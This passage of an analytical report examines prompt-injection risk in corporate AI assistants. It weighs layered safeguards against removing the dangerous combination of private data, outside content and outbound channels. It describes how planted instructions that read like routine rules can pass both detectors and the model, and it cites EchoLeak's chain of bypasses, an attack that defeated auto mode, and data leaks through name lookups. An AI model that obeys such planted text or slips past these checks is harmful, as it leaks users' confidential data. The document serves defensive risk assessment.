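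Multiplying the layers' failure rates is right only if the failures are independent. Otherwise, the calculation should use the model's failure rate on documents that got past the filter, and the sandbox's failure rate on attacks that controlled the model. If wording that gets past the filter also works on the model half the time, the result rises to 0.25%, or one in 400. In a month when the attacker also has a working escape, it rises to 2.5%, or one in 40. The simple product could therefore be too low by a factor of 125 even if each layer's published figure is accurate.

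Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. Safeguards that are similar can fail this way. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested are neural networks, like the assistant's model, and both judge the same text. A planted instruction that reads like a routine office rule can pass the detector because it looks harmless and control the model because it looks legitimate. The researchers' attacks still worked against several detectors combined, and they concluded that adding more doesn't solve the underlying problem. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

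Rehberger's attack on auto mode defeated two layers, one that inspects incoming text for instructions and one that inspects the model's actions for danger. Anthropic writes in its system card that an attack has to defeat both "independently". An attack does have to defeat both, but that doesn't make their failures statistically independent, because an attack made of ordinary-looking text and actions gives neither layer much to detect.

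Safeguards can also fail together because they run in the same place. For example, a network filter on the host fails along with the sandbox once an attacker has root there.

Another cause is the attacker's preparation, because an attacker who tests an attack against the whole product sends only the version that got past every layer. *EchoLeak* describes a chain of four such bypasses, so the safeguards' average success rate against malicious emails in general had little bearing on that attack.

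Anthropic's coding tests give a rare measurement of how much a second layer adds. When the company switched on probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions, the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 fell from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios broken fell from 13 to four. Roughly a third of the attacks that would have controlled the model still got through, so an estimate of the combined risk should multiply the model's own failure rate by a third. A filter's miss rate on all malicious text would probably be lower, because that text includes many clumsy attacks that the model would have ignored anyway.

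A company can ask its vendor to make the same measurement by collecting attacks that work with a safeguard switched off, then counting how many still work with it on. When nobody can test a pair of safeguards this way, it helps to ask what single event could disable both. If a filter and a model both read the supplier's document, a convincing document could get past both. A filter and a rule that blocks all outside network connections are much less likely to fail together, because the rule doesn't depend on how convincing the document is.

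### Guarantees and their conditions

Containment can still be predictable, because some statements about an assistant hold under certain conditions no matter how thoroughly an attacker has fooled the model. A vendor that offers a guarantee should be able to name those conditions.

| Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Code in the sandbox can't send data outside | The isolation holds; something outside the sandbox blocks every route, including name lookups, file services and storage shared with other customers; the block also covers the host |
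| The assistant can't open a file that its user can't open | Every search and tool uses the user's own rights; the access check works; no other system holds a copy with older, wider permissions |
| The assistant can't send a message to an outsider | It has no tool that can send one, and no other component, such as the app that displays its answers, contacts an outside address on its behalf |
| A planted document can't choose who receives a message | The product uses information-flow control, labels the document correctly, and keeps the label when agents pass work on |
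| An attack can't continue into the next session | The vendor destroys the sandbox; no memory entry, schedule or added Skill survives; the assistant can't find the document again |

The conditions are demanding, but people can check most of them, and a failure usually has a definite, fixable cause. By contrast, a statement such as "the model resists 99.8% of attacks" describes past attempts and may not apply to an attacker who tries something new.

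Nobody can guarantee that the assistant will use a permitted tool only for its intended purpose. An assistant that may search mail and write to a supplier could be manipulated into sending the supplier the wrong thing. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes Anthropic's documentation for hosted agents, which states that the model's behaviour is not a security control. The documentation also explains that permission to connect to a site covers the whole site, including operations the company never had in mind. A company can narrow the permission, but there will always be some useful access left that an attacker could misuse.

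Containment also cannot guarantee an accurate answer, because planted text can distort a summary without breaching any of the sandbox's boundaries. The purchasing employee would need to check the important figures against the document herself, or have ordinary software extract them.

No vendor can promise that its sandbox has no unknown flaws, so the guarantees in the table that depend on isolation hold only until someone finds a way around it.

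### Layered safeguards, or no dangerous combination at all

Most vendors respond to these limits by adding safeguards and fixing flaws quickly. Willison instead recommends not giving any one assistant private data, outside content and a way to send data out. Whether a buyer can accept an assistant such as Copilot at all, since it normally has all three, depends on which approach the buyer takes.

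The rapid improvement in results is the best argument for layers. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios with both of auto mode's layers on. Without them, the success rate was 3.7%. About two months earlier, VentureBeat put the rate for Opus 4.8 before safeguards at about 31%.

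Anthropic also argues that its adaptive tests overstate the danger. The test attacker optimises against the exact scenarios and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its assistant, and risks detection with every attempt. Once an attack is detected, a hosted vendor can fix the flaw for all its customers at once. Companies already accept imperfect defences elsewhere. Employees open attachments from strangers, for example, even though mail filters miss some of the malicious ones.

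Layers also keep the assistant useful. Removing one of the three conditions would interfere with everyday tasks, such as the employee's reply to the supplier, to prevent an attack that may never happen.

Government advice only partly supports this position, because the NCSC wants some of the safeguards to work regardless of how the model behaves. That advice is closer to Willison's view than vendors' marketing usually is.

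In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison calls EchoLeak a variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, and expects the same failure wherever the three conditions occur together. His argument is that attackers choose their attempts rather than making them at random. A safeguard that stops 99.8% of attempts therefore protects less than that rate suggests, because an attacker looks for the other 0.2% and can then use the same method against every company with that assistant. The evidence from adaptive attacks supports him. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had reported attack success rates near zero, and auto mode's rate was zero only until Rehberger designed an attack for it.

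Removing a condition also makes the company's safety depend less on how good the next attack is. If an assistant can't send anything out by any route, the salary tables will stay inside however persuasive the supplier's document is. The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If so, there is a strong reason to build systems that remain safe when an injection succeeds.

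But removing a condition depends on someone knowing every way data can get out, which supporters of this approach can overlook. The leaks through name lookups and file services happened in products whose designers thought they had blocked every route. This safeguard can therefore fail too, though it tends to fail in ways that people can find and fix.

On present evidence, Willison is right about assistants that can reach data worth a determined attacker's time, such as merger plans or customers' bank details. Nobody has yet shown that layered model-based safeguards can withstand a skilled attacker who can practise on them. The vendors' argument is stronger for assistants that handle routine documents, because few attackers would spend weeks on such a target and the safeguards stop most careless attempts.

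Several kinds of evidence could change that judgement, and the most useful would be a long public contest against a complete product with every safeguard switched on. Participants would need to know how the safeguards work, have months to prepare, and be offered prizes large enough to justify the effort. Organisers should report the share of scenarios broken, along with the attempts. If skilled attackers broke almost none in a year, across several model releases, the case for layers would be much stronger than it is now. If each new defence fell within weeks, as auto mode did, relying on such defences for valuable data would be hard to justify. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, even for the kinds of attack the test included.

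Records from real use would help too. Vendors could publish how many planted instructions their filters find in customers' documents, and how many attacks they later discover got through. So far, researchers have found most of the known flaws before anyone reported an attack that used them. This is somewhat reassuring, but gaps in the logs mean a theft could have gone unnoticed.

The easiest part to measure is how much Willison's approach would disrupt employees' work. A company can do this itself by counting how many of its employees' requests over a month needed private data, outside content and a way to send data out in the same session. If 3% did, splitting the assistant's abilities would inconvenience few people, and those requests could go through a slower route with a person's approval. If 40% did, the company would give up much of what it is paying for, and the quality of the vendor's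 layers would matter much more.
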